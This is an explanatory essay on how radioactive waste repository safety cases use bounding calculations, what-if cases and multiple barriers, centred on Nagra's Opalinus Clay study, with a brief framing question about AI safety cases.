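# Bounding calculations and robustness arguments in radioactive waste disposal, and whether AI safety cases could use them

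## What a repository safety assessment must show

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels, usually between 200 and 1,000 metres underground, where a country intends to leave its most hazardous radioactive waste permanently. The United States runs one for long-lived waste, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, and the most advanced project for spent reactor fuel is Onkalo, on the west coast of Finland. Before burying any waste, a repository's builders have to persuade a regulator that people will be safe from it for hundreds of thousands of years.

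Since nobody can test that claim by waiting, disposal organisations have developed ways of arguing for safety that do not need an accurate forecast. In a bounding calculation, analysts choose assumptions meant to push the calculated harm above anything that could really happen, then check whether even that figure is acceptable. In a robustness argument, they try to show that the repository would still be safe if parts of it failed or if they had misjudged something. AI developers face a similar problem when they publish a model's parameters, because they cannot recall them and have to judge beforehand what strangers might do with them. Whether these arguments could help AI developers depends on why they work or fail for waste.

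### How the waste could reach people

*Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report* (Johnson, Schneider and colleagues, 2002), for example, assesses a Swiss repository design. It is the main safety study by Nagra, the cooperative that Switzerland's nuclear utilities and federal government founded in 1972 to prepare the disposal of their waste. The repository would lie about 650 metres down in the Zürcher Weinland, a region of northern Switzerland that Nagra was then investigating. The rock there is Opalinus Clay, a claystone that formed from fine mud in a shallow sea some 180 million years ago. The repository would take 2,065 canisters of spent fuel, 730 canisters of high-level waste (the residue of reprocessing, melted into glass) and about 7,300 cubic metres of less active but long-lived waste. Each spent-fuel canister has steel walls at least 15 centimetres thick and lies in a tunnel 2.5 metres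 wide, surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet.

Disposal engineers use the word barrier for any part of this system, made or natural, that prevents or slows the release of radioactive substances. The steel, the fuel or glass itself, the bentonite and the surrounding rock are all barriers, and a radioactive atom has to get past every one of them:

- Water seeps back into the sealed tunnels and corrodes the steel until a canister breaches.
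- The water then reaches the fuel or glass and dissolves it, very slowly.
- Dissolved substances move out through the bentonite and into the rock. Opalinus Clay lets so little water through that they travel mainly by diffusion, the random drift of dissolved particles from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce. In a fractured rock, flowing groundwater could carry them much faster.
- Some of them reach water-bearing layers above or below the clay, which dilute them, and eventually the water that people drink and use on their crops.

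Each step delays the release, and radioactive atoms decay in the meantime. After a time *t*, the fraction of a substance that remains is 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is its half-life. Johnson and colleagues expected the canisters to hold for at least 10,000 years. Caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, would go through more than 300 half-lives in that time and be gone before any water touched the fuel. About three quarters of the plutonium-239 (half-life roughly 24,000 years) would remain, but plutonium sticks to clay so strongly that nearly all of it decays on the way out. Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 16 million years and clay hardly holds it back, so no canister or rock layer can contain it until it decays. The repository can only release it slowly and let the surrounding water dilute it.

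### The dose limit

Regulators express the harm in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the effect on the body. Natural sources give an average person between 2 and 3 mSv a year. A dose limit is the highest yearly dose to a person that a regulator accepts from a repository. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many national regulators follow, suggests 0.3 mSv a year. In a 1993 guideline, HSK-R-21, the Swiss regulators set a stricter limit of 0.1 mSv a year for everything they could reasonably expect to happen, and required the dose to stay below it at all times. For unlikely events, they instead limited the yearly risk of death to one in a million. They also required that the repository stay safe after it is sealed without anyone having to do anything. Nearly all the hard questions concern this time after sealing, called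 the post-closure period.

Analysts calculate this dose for a small hypothetical group who live where exposure would be highest and have present-day diets and habits. The Swiss regulators wrote that such doses are indicators and should not be treated as predictions of what a real population will receive. The international commission goes further, holding that dose loses its direct connection with damage to health after a few generations because people and their way of life will have changed. A calculated dose of 0.05 mSv in the year 200,000 therefore expresses a release of radioactive substances on a scale that regulators can interpret.

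With a limit, analysts also need to show only that the true dose in year *t*, *D*(*t*), never exceeds 0.1 mSv. They don't have to calculate *D*(*t*) itself. It is enough to find a number *B* that is below 0.1 mSv and certainly larger than *D*(*t*) in every year, even if *B* is a thousand times the true dose. Comparing *B* with the limit is trivial, and the difficulty is in establishing that *D*(*t*) is certainly below *B*.

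### Why nobody can check the forecast

Johnson and colleagues took about one million years as the period that matters most, based on how the toxicity of spent fuel declines. Making one tonne of reactor fuel takes about eight tonnes of natural uranium, and after some 300,000 years the spent fuel is no more toxic than that uranium. After a million years, its toxicity is well below that of enough natural uranium ore to fill the repository's tunnels. They still ran their calculations out to ten million years, but conceded that some of their assumptions might no longer hold by then.

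No experiment can run for nearly that long. The Swiss plan includes a pilot facility, where engineers would seal a small, representative part of the waste early and monitor it for a long time after closing the rest of the repository. This monitoring might detect unexpected early behavior, but it could provide little evidence about the release of iodine from canisters that ought to stay intact for 10,000 years. Johnson and colleagues point out that the better a repository is, the later any release comes, and the harder it is to estimate the resulting dose with confidence.

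Some parts of the system can also be predicted further ahead than others. Johnson and colleagues thought they could put reasonable limits on the behaviour of a deep, stable clay layer for about a million years, on the landscape and human populations above it for a few hundred years, and on individual habits for perhaps a few tens of years. They therefore used one standard description of the surface for almost all their calculations and explored other climates and landscapes separately.

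In the 1990s a group of earth scientists argued that nobody can validate models of this kind. The disposal organisations did not claim proof either. International guidance, which Johnson and colleagues followed, states that absolute proof of safety is impossible over such periods and sets the standard as a "reasonable expectation" of safety.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Johnson and colleagues sorted what could be wrong with their calculation under four headings.

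*Scenario uncertainty* concerns the broad course of events. In the expected course, dissolved substances move slowly out through the clay. But corroding steel produces gas, which might carry radioactive carbon-14 out by a separate route, and someone might drill into the repository after it has been forgotten.

*Conceptual uncertainty* is uncertainty about how to model a given course of events. For example, the rock layers just above and below the Opalinus Clay also let little water through. Analysts can model them as extra barriers or leave them out, and the calculated dose depends on which they choose.

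*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers used in a model whose structure is settled, such as the year in which a canister breaches. Some of it comes from natural variation in the rock, and some from extrapolating short laboratory measurements to very long times.

*Completeness uncertainty* is the possibility that everyone has overlooked something important. Analysts cannot name what they have overlooked, but they can search for it systematically. Johnson and colleagues compiled a list of every feature, event and process (FEP) that might affect the repository, compared it with an international list, and checked that they had not dropped anything without a reason. The Swiss regulators allowed some deliberate omissions, including a meteorite strike large enough to uncover the repository, because the impact itself would do far more harm than the released waste.

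The sorting is partly subjective, as its users admitted, because one doubt can often go under two headings. But the last heading does differ from the others. People can argue about the range of a parameter or run a second model beside the first, but no calculation can include a process that nobody has thought of. Nine specialists reviewed the Swiss study for the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety of Disposal of Spent Fuel, HLW and Long-lived ILW in Switzerland* (2004). They accepted that Nagra could not absolutely prove that no dangerous uncertainty remained, but they were convinced by its argument that one was highly unlikely to remain. Their conclusion is an expert judgement about the quality of Nagra's search, with no probability attached.

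### Four answers to one question

Analysts can answer the question "How large will the dose be?" in at least four ways, and much of the argument in this field arises because people want different kinds of answer. A canister's lifetime illustrates the differences.

A best estimate is a result calculated from the values and models that analysts think most likely to be true. They would estimate when the steel will probably fail and treat every other quantity the same way. Researchers who want to learn from the calculation how a repository would really behave favour this approach. A best estimate alone doesn't show how far off it might be.

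In a probabilistic calculation, analysts give each uncertain quantity a range, with some values likelier than others, draw a value for each at random, calculate the dose, and repeat. For spent fuel, Johnson and colleagues did this 1,000 times. The resulting spread of doses gives an average and the share of runs above the limit. A calculation of the whole repository's behaviour and the resulting doses is called a performance assessment. US regulators favour the probabilistic kind, and they built their rules for the New Mexico plant and for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada around it. However, the ranges are partly opinion for a process that nobody has observed for longer than a few decades.

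A bounding value is meant to be higher than any dose that could occur, not to estimate the likely dose. To calculate one, analysts might assume that every canister fails after exactly 10,000 years, although the engineers regard that as a minimum. An assumption chosen because it should make the calculated harm larger than the real harm is called conservative. Johnson and colleagues used the term more strictly than most. They called an assumption pessimistic if it lay towards the bad end of what might be true, and conservative only if they knew it to be worse than anything that could be true. Programmes at an early stage favour bounds because they don't require exact figures for things that have not yet been measured. Johnson and colleagues stated that their aim at that point was "a reasonable upper bound" on the consequences of each uncertainty, and that precision could come later.

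The fourth answer is that the safety case is robust, meaning that the remaining uncertainties and failures do not overturn the conclusion that the system is safe. For example, a calculation might assume that the canisters fail far sooner than any engineer believes. If the clay alone still keeps the dose below the limit, then even justified doubts about the steel do not threaten the conclusion. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) favours this approach. It recommends several barriers that work in different physical and chemical ways, so that one can make up for much of another's shortfall. A calculation like this can test the design even when the evidence rules out its starting assumption, though its result is then no use as an estimate of the dose.

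These answers can support one another, and Nagra used something of each, but they do not all address the same uncertainties. Random sampling deals well with parameter uncertainty, but it does not account for a wrong model unless the analysts sample several models. A bound holds only within the model that produced it. Robustness covers a little more, since a second barrier may also compensate for an unforeseen failure of the first, provided that one cause does not disable both.

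### The safety case

All these calculations go into a safety case, which is the set of arguments, analyses and evidence that a developer uses to justify the claim that a particular system will be safe. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (2012) describes the safety assessment, which contains the dose calculations, as an essential component of the safety case. International safety standards also require the developer to present supporting evidence and reasoning with the results, including reasoning about the quality of the assessment itself.

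In the Swiss study, much of that evidence concerned the site. Geologists had drilled a borehole about 1,000 metres deep at Benken, surveyed the surrounding rock with seismic waves, and studied the same clay in railway tunnels and in an underground laboratory at Mont Terri. They found no nearby resources that seemed likely to attract future drilling. Johnson and colleagues also compared the radioactivity that would leave the clay with the natural flow of radioactivity in the region. Unlike a dose estimate, this comparison does not depend on what people will eat in 100,000 years. It still relies on the model of how substances cross the clay, so it checks only part of the calculation.

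A developer presents a new version of the safety case at each major decision, from choosing a site to closing the tunnels. An early version can rest on fairly general assumptions about the rock, but the version submitted for permission to build needs much more detail. Until closure, the regulator can still ask for changes and, in the Swiss plan, operators can still take the waste out. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises against relying on monitoring after closure, because future societies may lose the interest or ability to continue it. The safety case for closure must therefore hold even if nobody is there to correct problems.

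## Bounding calculations that overstate the dose on purpose

Nagra's analysts recorded what they assumed about almost every part of their repository and how it compared with what they expected to happen. That makes their study a good example of how to build a bound and how hard it is to build a complete one. Johnson and colleagues organised the work around a calculation called the Reference Case, in which every barrier works broadly as intended but many details are worse than they thought likely. They then changed its assumptions, singly or in groups, to produce a wide range of other cases.

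### Assumptions from the canister to the well

In the Reference Case, all 2,795 canisters of spent fuel and high-level waste fail in the same year, 10,000 years after burial. Real canisters would fail at different times, so their releases would overlap less. Once a canister has failed, the calculation lets water reach the waste and dissolved substances leave as if the steel were not there. Johnson and colleagues also ignored any protection from the thin steel flasks around the glass and from the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, although the alloy corrodes very slowly.

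Johnson and colleagues then had to decide how fast the fuel dissolves. Uranium oxide hardly dissolves in water without oxygen, and deep groundwater contains almost none. But radiation from the fuel splits water molecules, and some of the fragments attack the fuel much as oxygen would. They expected the oxygen-free chemistry to prevail, in which case the fuel would dissolve extremely slowly. They nevertheless assumed that radiation controls the rate, and chose a pessimistic value from laboratory experiments and observations in nature. Even so, only about 4.5 percent of the fuel dissolves within a million years in their calculation.

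A typical path from a tunnel to the edge of the Opalinus Clay is about 50 metres long, but the Reference Case uses the shortest, 40 metres. Johnson and colleagues expected the rock layers above and below the clay to hold substances back significantly as well, but they ignored those layers. The Reference Case assumes that whatever leaves the clay immediately reaches the gravel beside the Rhine, and that the people who sink wells there grow all their own food nearby.

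The assumptions about the less active waste are more pessimistic. Much of its radioactivity is inside pieces of metal that would corrode very slowly, and the waste is in steel drums inside concrete containers. But the Reference Case assumes that all of the radioactivity is free to dissolve after 100 years.

### Helpful processes held in reserve

Some of these omissions have a formal status. In the volume of Nagra's *Project Opalinus Clay* that deals with features, events and processes, the analysts defined a reserve FEP as one that they thought likely to occur and good for safety, but deliberately kept out of the calculations. The usual reason was that they lacked the data or the software to calculate its effect. The list includes these processes:

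- As fuel, glass and steel corrode, new minerals form, and dissolved radioactive atoms can become part of them. Chemists call this co-precipitation.
- Radioactive atoms can stick to the rust of the canisters.
- Some atoms that stick to clay may never come off again, whereas the models let all of them come off eventually.
- Water in the bentonite already contains some natural uranium and other elements, which reduces how much of the same element can dissolve from the waste.
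- Water takes a long time to refill the tunnels, and corrosion can't properly start until it does.

Johnson and colleagues counted co-precipitation only for radium. They had the necessary data for radium, and it matters more than most substances because uranium-238 goes on producing it for billions of years.

Nagra kept a running list of its reserve FEPs, so a later team can study one and count it if another part of the safety case turns out weaker than hoped. But most of them would probably do little to lower the peak dose in the Reference Case. Co-precipitation and sticking to rust mainly hold back metals such as plutonium and neptunium, and nearly all of those decay before they get through the clay. These FEPs would matter more if the clay were a poorer barrier than the analysts believed.

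### The calculated doses

With these assumptions, the highest yearly dose from spent fuel is below 0.0001 mSv, more than a thousand times lower than the Swiss limit. It occurs after about a million years, and iodine-129 accounts for most of it. The vitrified high-level waste gives about 0.0000001 mSv, a million times below the limit. The less active waste gives between 0.000001 and 0.00001 mSv.

High-level waste starts out about a hundred times more toxic than the less active waste, but it produces a smaller dose because it contains much less iodine. Only iodine-129, chlorine-36, selenium-79 and carbon-14 in organic molecules get through the clay in amounts large enough to contribute noticeably to the dose.

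### Why clay stops most substances

A simple model accounts for most of this result, and anyone can work it through by hand. A diffusing atom moves at random, so the time it needs to cross a layer grows with the square of the layer's thickness. Johnson and colleagues estimated this time as

*t*<sub>d</sub> = *L*²*R*/*D*

where *L* is the thickness of the clay. *D* is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the substance spreads through the water in the clay's pores. *R* accounts for sorption, the tendency of dissolved atoms to stick to clay surfaces. It equals 1 for a substance that does not stick, and 1,000 for one that spends 99.9 percent of its time stuck.

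Iodine dissolves as a negatively charged ion, and the Reference Case uses a *D* of 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres per second for such ions, or about 0.00054 square metres per year. With *L* at 40 metres and no sorption, *t*<sub>d</sub> is 1,600 divided by 0.00054, or about 3 million years. Other dissolved substances diffuse about five times faster and would take some 600,000 years without sorption, but most of them do stick and take far longer.

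What matters for safety is how this time compares with the half-life, *T*. Suppose that a substance enters the clay at a constant rate, that only diffusion moves it, and that things have settled into a steady state. In any thin slice of clay, the amount diffusing in must then equal the amount diffusing out plus the amount decaying there. The solution is a concentration that falls by the same fraction with every further metre, and the share of the substance that gets through before it decays is

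*f* = exp(−√(ln 2 × *t*<sub>d</sub>/*T*))

If crossing the clay takes 100 half-lives, *f* is about 0.02 percent. If it takes 1,000, as it does for most of the substances in the waste, fewer than four atoms in a trillion get through. If a substance's half-life is fifty times its crossing time (a ratio of 0.02), about 89 percent of it gets through.

Organic carbon-14 can serve as a check on the formula. Its half-life is 5,730 years and it hardly sticks to the clay, so it takes a little over 100 half-lives to cross. In the full computer calculation for the less active waste, about half of this carbon decays before it enters the clay, and 0.02 percent of the original amount gets out the other side. So roughly 0.04 percent of the carbon that enters the clay gets through, about twice what the formula gives.

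Much of the difference comes from how the two calculations treat the far edge of the clay. The formula treats the clay as endless, so an atom 40 metres out may wander back and decay. In the Reference Case, an atom that reaches the edge goes straight to the surface and never returns. Iodine shows the same effect. Its crossing time is between 0.2 and 0.4 of its half-life, depending on how much weak sorption one allows for, so the formula lets 60 to 70 percent through. In the full calculation, about 89 percent of the iodine in the vitrified waste gets out of the clay, so a simpler model is not necessarily more cautious.

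Using the typical 50 metres instead of 40 in the formula would make *t*<sub>d</sub> more than 50% longer. The amount of iodine getting through would barely change, but the amount of organic carbon-14 would fall by a factor of about eight.

### Why iodine gives such a small dose

Most of the iodine that leaves the waste also gets through the clay, so its dose stays small mainly because the clay spreads the release over a very long time.

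This matters most for the iodine that comes out first. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its iodine collects in cracks, between the grains of the fuel and in the gap between the fuel and its metal tube. Johnson and colleagues assumed that this share, 9 percent for one of their reference fuels, dissolves as soon as the canister fails. The rest is released only as the fuel itself dissolves. The first share therefore enters the bentonite as a pulse. Some of its atoms cross quickly and others take a million years or more, so the release at the far side is low and spread over a long time. The bentonite flattens the pulse first, and the Opalinus Clay then lowers the peak release rate by about a factor of a hundred.

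This also explains why one of the most visible conservative assumptions has so little effect. When Johnson and colleagues varied the time of canister failure over a wide range, the peak dose hardly changed. Ten thousand years is short compared with the time iodine spends in the clay, and earlier failure doesn't release a larger pulse. The team still wanted durable canisters, because if the waste stays dry while it is hot, analysts don't have to model the most complicated period.

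### Where the Reference Case is not a bound

Most of the assumptions described so far push the dose up. But Johnson and colleagues also published a long table showing how they treated each uncertainty, and many of the entries are labelled "likely / expected". The selection below includes both kinds of assumption.

| Input | Reference Case | How Johnson and colleagues classed it | Worse value in another case |
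|---|---|---|---|
| Canister lifetime | 10,000 years | pessimistic | 1,000 years |
| Rock layers beyond the clay | ignored | conservative | already the worst case |
| Energy drawn from the fuel in the reactor | 48 gigawatt-days per tonne | likely / expected | up to 75 |
| Rate at which the glass dissolves | taken directly from experiments | likely / expected | about 100 times faster |
| Water flow through the clay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second | likely / expected | 10 times faster |
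| How readily substances dissolve and stick near the waste | realistic chemical data | realistic | pessimistic data |
| Bentonite next to the hot canisters | unchanged | likely / expected | inner half altered by heat |

Even the labels are open to argument. The water flow in the table amounts to about 0.6 cubic metres through each square metre of clay in a million years. Elsewhere in the same study, Johnson and colleagues described the hydraulic values behind it as conservative, because unusually high water pressures inside the clay suggest the water there is hardly moving. They did not use a lower flow, because laboratory measurements did not support one.

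A more serious difficulty is that some of the conservative choices have little effect on the dose. Johnson and colleagues used their 1,000 random runs for spent fuel to rank the inputs by their influence on the peak dose. The most influential was how strongly iodine sticks to the clay, followed by how fast water flows through the clay, how much iodine dissolves immediately, how fast iodine diffuses and how long the path is. Of these, the path length is the clearest case of a deliberately pessimistic value. Ignoring the outer rock layers also raises the calculated iodine dose, but many of the conservative assumptions about canisters and corrosion have little effect on it.

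The Reference Case therefore does not give the highest dose that the analysts' own data allow. In the worst of the 1,000 runs, water flowed about nine times faster than in the Reference Case, iodine stuck a tenth as strongly, and 12 percent of it dissolved immediately. The Reference Case also does not assume the worst climate. In a drier climate, less water would dilute the iodine, so the same release would give people a dose about ten times higher.

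The margin is large enough to cover all this. The worst random run stayed below 0.001 mSv a year, and multiplying that by ten for a dry climate gives less than 0.01 mSv a year, still under a tenth of the limit. This arithmetic is rough, but it supports the conclusion better than the Reference Case alone because it uses pessimistic values for the inputs that control the dose.

The models and data volume of Nagra's *Project Opalinus Clay* describes its results as "upper bounds for, rather than predictions of, expected doses". An upper bound on the expected dose can still lie below the worst dose that could occur. To find out how far they had biased each calculation, Nagra's analysts also classified the assumptions behind every case as realistic, pessimistic or conservative, an exercise they called a "bias audit". Such an audit can't catch an error that nobody suspects, but it stops a team from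 calling a calculation conservative on the basis of a few prominent choices.

A bound on the dose from one route to the surface also doesn't limit the dose from the others. The Reference Case covers only substances that dissolve and travel in water. Johnson and colleagues made a separate, simple calculation for carbon-14 that might escape as methane with the gas from corroding steel. They assumed that gas leaves the clay as fast as the repository produces it, that all the methane then dissolves in groundwater, and that the water goes straight into people's wells. They counted no loss to the air. With the steel corrosion rate and storage space they considered realistic, the dose came to about 0.001 mSv a year or less. That is a hundredth of the limit, but it could be ten times more than the peak in the Reference Case.

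### What the method gains

The treatment of dissolving fuel shows the main benefit of a bounding calculation. Scientists disagreed, or at least were unsure, about which chemical process would control the rate, and settling the question might have taken years of experiments. Johnson and colleagues used the process that gives the higher rate and found that the dose was still far too small to matter. They needed to know only that the true rate was unlikely to be higher than the one they used.

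This suited the early stage of the Swiss programme. In 2002, Nagra did not expect a formal decision on a site before about 2020 and was asking the government only to concentrate further work on one rock in one region.

Outsiders can also follow the reasoning. Someone who doubts that plutonium will stay underground can look up its sorption, put it into the diffusion formula and see how far sorption would have to fall before a noticeable amount escaped. Nagra published its equations and data so that readers could check the results. Developers elsewhere use simple models for the same purpose. Radioactive Waste Management's *Geological Disposal Generic Post-closure Safety Assessment* (2016), prepared before the UK had a site, pairs "insight models" of single barriers with probabilistic models of the whole system.

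Finally, a large margin means a programme can still meet the dose limit if an assumption turns out to be too optimistic. Johnson and colleagues based the waste volume on 60 years of operation of the five Swiss reactors, or 192 gigawatt-years of electricity, and ran another case for 300 gigawatt-years. If the dose grows roughly in line with the amount of spent fuel, it would rise by a little over half, and a dose a thousand times below the limit would still be far below it.

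These benefits depend on the overstated dose still falling well below the limit. If the Reference Case had given a dose of 0.2 mSv, twice the Swiss limit, it would not have shown that the repository was dangerous, because the true dose could still have been a thousand times lower. The analysts would have had to replace their cautious assumptions with realistic ones, starting with those that affected the result most.

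### Safety cases since 2024

Nagra no longer proposes a repository in the Zürcher Weinland. In November 2024, it applied for a general licence for a repository for low-, intermediate- and high-level waste at Nördlich Lägern, another region of northern Switzerland. After a first check, the authorities asked it to clarify several points. ANS's *Nagra publishes license applications for Swiss geologic repository* reports that Nagra resubmitted the documents on June 19, 2025 and published them two years earlier than the law required.

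The new application still relies in important ways on the same kind of argument. Nagra based its demonstration of safety on an example design, which it will develop further for later licences. It therefore has to show that a workable version of the repository would protect people, but doesn't have to forecast exactly what it will build. Nagra also says one decisive reason for choosing Nördlich Lägern was that the rock zone that would contain the waste is thickest there. By the diffusion formula, doubling the thickness quadruples the crossing time, whatever the diffusion coefficient is. Analysts have also kept to pessimistic values when calculating what would happen if someone accidentally drilled into the waste there.

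The UK's Low Level Waste Repository, near Drigg on the coast of north-west England, has taken waste since 1959, at first in shallow trenches and since 1988 in concrete-lined vaults. In 2026 its operator submitted a new safety case that covers thousands of years into the future, described in Nuclear Waste Services' *LLW Repository 2026 Environmental Safety Case Submission* (2026). As in Switzerland, analysts calculate the effects on people and compare them with limits set by regulators. But the operator also works backwards from the limits to decide how much more waste the site can safely accept.

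Overstating the dose therefore has a drawback that it did not have in the Swiss study. If a calculation makes the dose from a certain kind of waste ten times too high, and that dose sets the allowance, the site will accept only a tenth of what it could safely take. The rest has to go elsewhere, possibly to a worse site. The operator is also considering whether to accept some less hazardous intermediate-level waste, and a heavily overstated dose could lead it to the wrong decision.

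UK rules create another difficulty for bounding, because the operator must stay below the limit and also show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That means comparing options, such as how thick to make the material under the final cap, which affects how much radon escapes. If an analyst overstates the dose by a factor of three for one design and thirty for another, the design with the lower calculated dose may have the higher true dose.

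Unlike Nagra, the operator can already measure what water carries as it drains through the old trenches, including tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Some of this water seeps into the ground. Staff use the measurements to better understand how the waste behaves, and they update the safety case as new data come in. The Environment Agency, which regulates the site, is reviewing the 2026 version, and the operator expects this to take several years.

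## What-if cases and multiple barriers

A bounding calculation does not protect against misjudgements of what is possible. For example, the water in the clay might move far faster than any measurement suggests, or a fracture might cross rock where geologists found none. To test robustness, analysts assume that such a misjudgement or failure has happened and check whether the dose would still stay below the limit.

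A what-if case shows how wrong analysts could be about one part of the system before the error mattered. It does not give an upper bound, because someone can always think of a worse failure. One calculation can also cover many smaller errors. If more flow always means a higher dose, and the dose is acceptable at a hundred times the expected flow, it is also acceptable at ten or fifty times.

Nagra's analysts called these calculations "what if?" cases. Each had to rest on an assumption that was outside the range that scientific evidence supports and that damaged one of the "pillars of safety", the features that do most to keep the repository safe. The pillars include the deep location, the clay rock, the underground chemistry, the bentonite, the canisters, and the fuel and glass. SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's spent fuel, ran similar calculations in its 2011 assessment, SR-Site,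 and called them residual scenarios.

### The Swiss cases

Nagra's team ran eleven what-if cases, some of them in several versions. The table gives the peak yearly doses for the most damaging cases and those that tested the most important assumptions. The last column gives the Swiss limit of 0.1 mSv divided by the higher dose in each row.

| Assumption | Spent fuel (mSv a year) | Less active waste (mSv a year) | Margin below the limit |
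|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case, for comparison | 0.000048 | 0.0000043 | 2,000 times |
| 30 metres of clay instead of 40 | 0.000081 | 0.0000073 | 1,200 times |
| Iodine does not stick to anything | 0.00011 | 0.0000097 | 900 times |
| Fuel dissolves 10 times faster | 0.00019 | does not apply | 500 times |
| Fuel dissolves 100 times faster | 0.00050 | does not apply | 200 times |
| One water-carrying fracture | 0.00013 | 0.00014 | 700 times |
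| One fracture, ten times more conductive | 0.00065 | 0.011 | 9 times |
| Water flows through the clay 100 times faster | 0.0019 | 0.00015 | 50 times |
| Poor canisters, fast-dissolving fuel and poor chemistry | 0.00043 | 0.0000087 | 230 times |
| The same, with 100 times the water flow | 0.010 | 0.00026 | 10 times |

The vitrified high-level waste stayed below 0.0001 mSv in every case.

In the Reference Case, diffusion and flowing water both carry iodine through the clay. With a hundred times the flow, the water carries nearly all of it, and the dose then rises in proportion to the flow. The peak dose for spent fuel is about forty times higher and comes after some 60,000 years instead of a million. With no flow at all, the dose falls to a little over a third of its Reference Case value. The analysts also classed this case as "what if?", but it may be close to the truth, given the high water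 pressures they found inside the clay.

The team knew of no credible process that could open a lasting, water-carrying fracture in Opalinus Clay, which swells and seals its own cracks, but they assumed one that crossed all 27 of the tunnels that hold spent fuel and high-level waste. Each metre of its width would carry about three litres of water a year, the same flow as through 5,000 square metres of intact clay. They also assumed that one canister in each tunnel released its contents into the fracture. The dose from spent fuel less than tripled, though the peak came soon after the canisters failed. With two fractures, each ten times more conductive and each taking the release from two canisters per tunnel, that dose reached 0.0027 mSv.

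The less active waste gave a higher dose because the analysts assumed that everything it released went into the fracture. Making the fracture ten times more conductive raised the dose about eightyfold, to 0.011 mSv, the highest in any of the what-if cases.

If the fuel dissolves a hundred times faster, it is all gone within a few hundred thousand years, which is short compared with the time iodine takes to cross the clay. The clay then receives nearly all the iodine as if in one pulse, about eleven times the 9 percent that one of the reference fuels releases at once. The full calculation gave a dose ten times higher. Even faster dissolution could hardly raise the dose further, since the fuel can't release more iodine than it contains.

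The diffusion formula explains why losing a quarter of the clay makes so little difference. Shortening the path from 40 metres to 30 cuts the crossing time, *t*<sub>d</sub>, to (30/40)², or 56 percent, of its earlier value. For a substance that took 100 half-lives to cross the 40 metres, the share getting through rises eightfold, from exp(−8.3) to exp(−6.2), or from about 0.02 to 0.2 percent. Organic carbon-14 is close to this example. For a substance that took 1,000 half-lives, the share rises about 700-fold, but fewer than three atoms in a billion get through.

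Little iodine decays on the way, so by the same formula only about 12 percent more of it gets out. Its peak dose rises by more because the release is spread over a shorter time. A pulse that crosses by diffusion alone emerges over a time proportional to *t*<sub>d</sub>, so its peak should rise by a factor of 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The analysts' full calculation for spent fuel gave 1.7.

The combined case assumes several failures at once. The canisters last only 100 years, the fuel and its metal tubes dissolve ten times faster, and dissolved substances stick less and dissolve more readily than the evidence suggests. Together these changes raise the dose from spent fuel about ninefold. A hundredfold increase in water flow raises it about fortyfold by itself. With everything combined, the dose rises some 200 times, which is far more than the sum of the two effects and a little over half their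 product. Testing failures only one at a time would have missed most of this increase.

Even the combined case does not include a dry climate, which raises the Reference Case dose about elevenfold. Applying that factor to the combined case would give about 0.11 mSv, slightly above the dose limit. But Swiss rules hold unlikely events to a risk limit of one in a million a year. At the rate Nagra used, 0.05 deaths per sievert (1,000 mSv), a dose of 0.11 mSv carries a risk of about five in a million. The repository would meet the risk limit if the chance of this combination were below about one in five, and Nagra regards the evidence as ruling the combination out.

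### What the reviewers thought

The specialists who reviewed the study for the Nuclear Energy Agency in 2004 found that the what-if cases gave "good complementary support" to the argument for safety. But they pointed out that the choice of cases was subjective and somewhat arbitrary, as Nagra had acknowledged. The cases did not correspond one to one with the pillars of safety they were supposed to test, and the reviewers asked for clearer criteria in future.

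In the fracture case, no evidence determines how conductive an impossible fracture should be. The analysts stopped after one tenfold increase in conductivity, when the dose from the less active waste was one-ninth of the limit. If another tenfold increase had raised the dose as steeply as the first, it would have gone well over the limit. The calculation can't show whether they should have gone further. A critic could say that they stopped while the result was still good, and a defender could say that they had already gone far beyond anything a geologist would accept.

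More fundamentally, the reviewers also thought it should be possible to make a safety case using only the real ranges of uncertainty. A programme that needed its what-if cases to make its case would in effect be asking a regulator to accept a conclusion based on events that the programme itself says cannot happen.

Nagra's safety case did not need what-if cases to show that doses would stay below the limit, because the doses from the cases that stayed within the evidence were already far below it. The analysts said that the what-if cases were meant to illustrate robustness and were not exhaustive. The reviewers added a practical reason for running them, that regulators and members of the public want to see them. What-if cases also help because the ranges are judgements and may be too narrow. If analysts believe that water flows through the clay at a certain rate, give or take a factor of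 ten, a case at a hundred times the rate protects them against having made the range too narrow. A what-if case is therefore most useful where people doubt the range, and adds little where the range is well established.

The reviewers noted that the what-if cases succeeded largely because Opalinus Clay holds substances back so well. The analysts damaged the clay in several ways but never removed it. Without the clay, the iodine dose might still be tolerable, because the clay lowers the peak iodine release about a hundredfold and a hundred times the Reference Case dose is about 0.005 mSv. But only the bentonite and low solubility would hold back plutonium and the other metals that stick to clay, and the what-if cases include no dose for that situation.

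The reviewers called the clay the dominant barrier and thought it allowed the repository to tolerate large uncertainties about the canisters, the bentonite and the waste. They still advised Nagra to keep a strong set of engineered barriers and continue reducing those uncertainties. This advice is cautious, and expensive to follow if the engineered barriers hardly change the dose.

### Should each barrier meet its own standard?

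US regulators have answered that question in two different ways. In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, published technical criteria for repositories under the heading 10 CFR 60. They included a separate minimum for each main part of the system, which the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, summarises:

- The waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for a period that the commission would set, between 300 and 1,000 years.
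- After that, the engineered barriers could release no more than one part in 100,000 of any radioactive substance a year.
- Groundwater had to meet a minimum condition as well, based on how long it took to travel from the site before anyone put waste there.

All this came on top of a limit on what the whole repository could release, which the Environmental Protection Agency was still preparing.

The commission described two objections in the Federal Register (1983). Critics argued that nobody had shown the minimums to be necessary or sufficient for meeting the overall limit, which was not yet final. They also argued that how well a barrier needs to perform depends on the site and design, so fixed numbers could force a developer to spend a great deal of money without improving safety.

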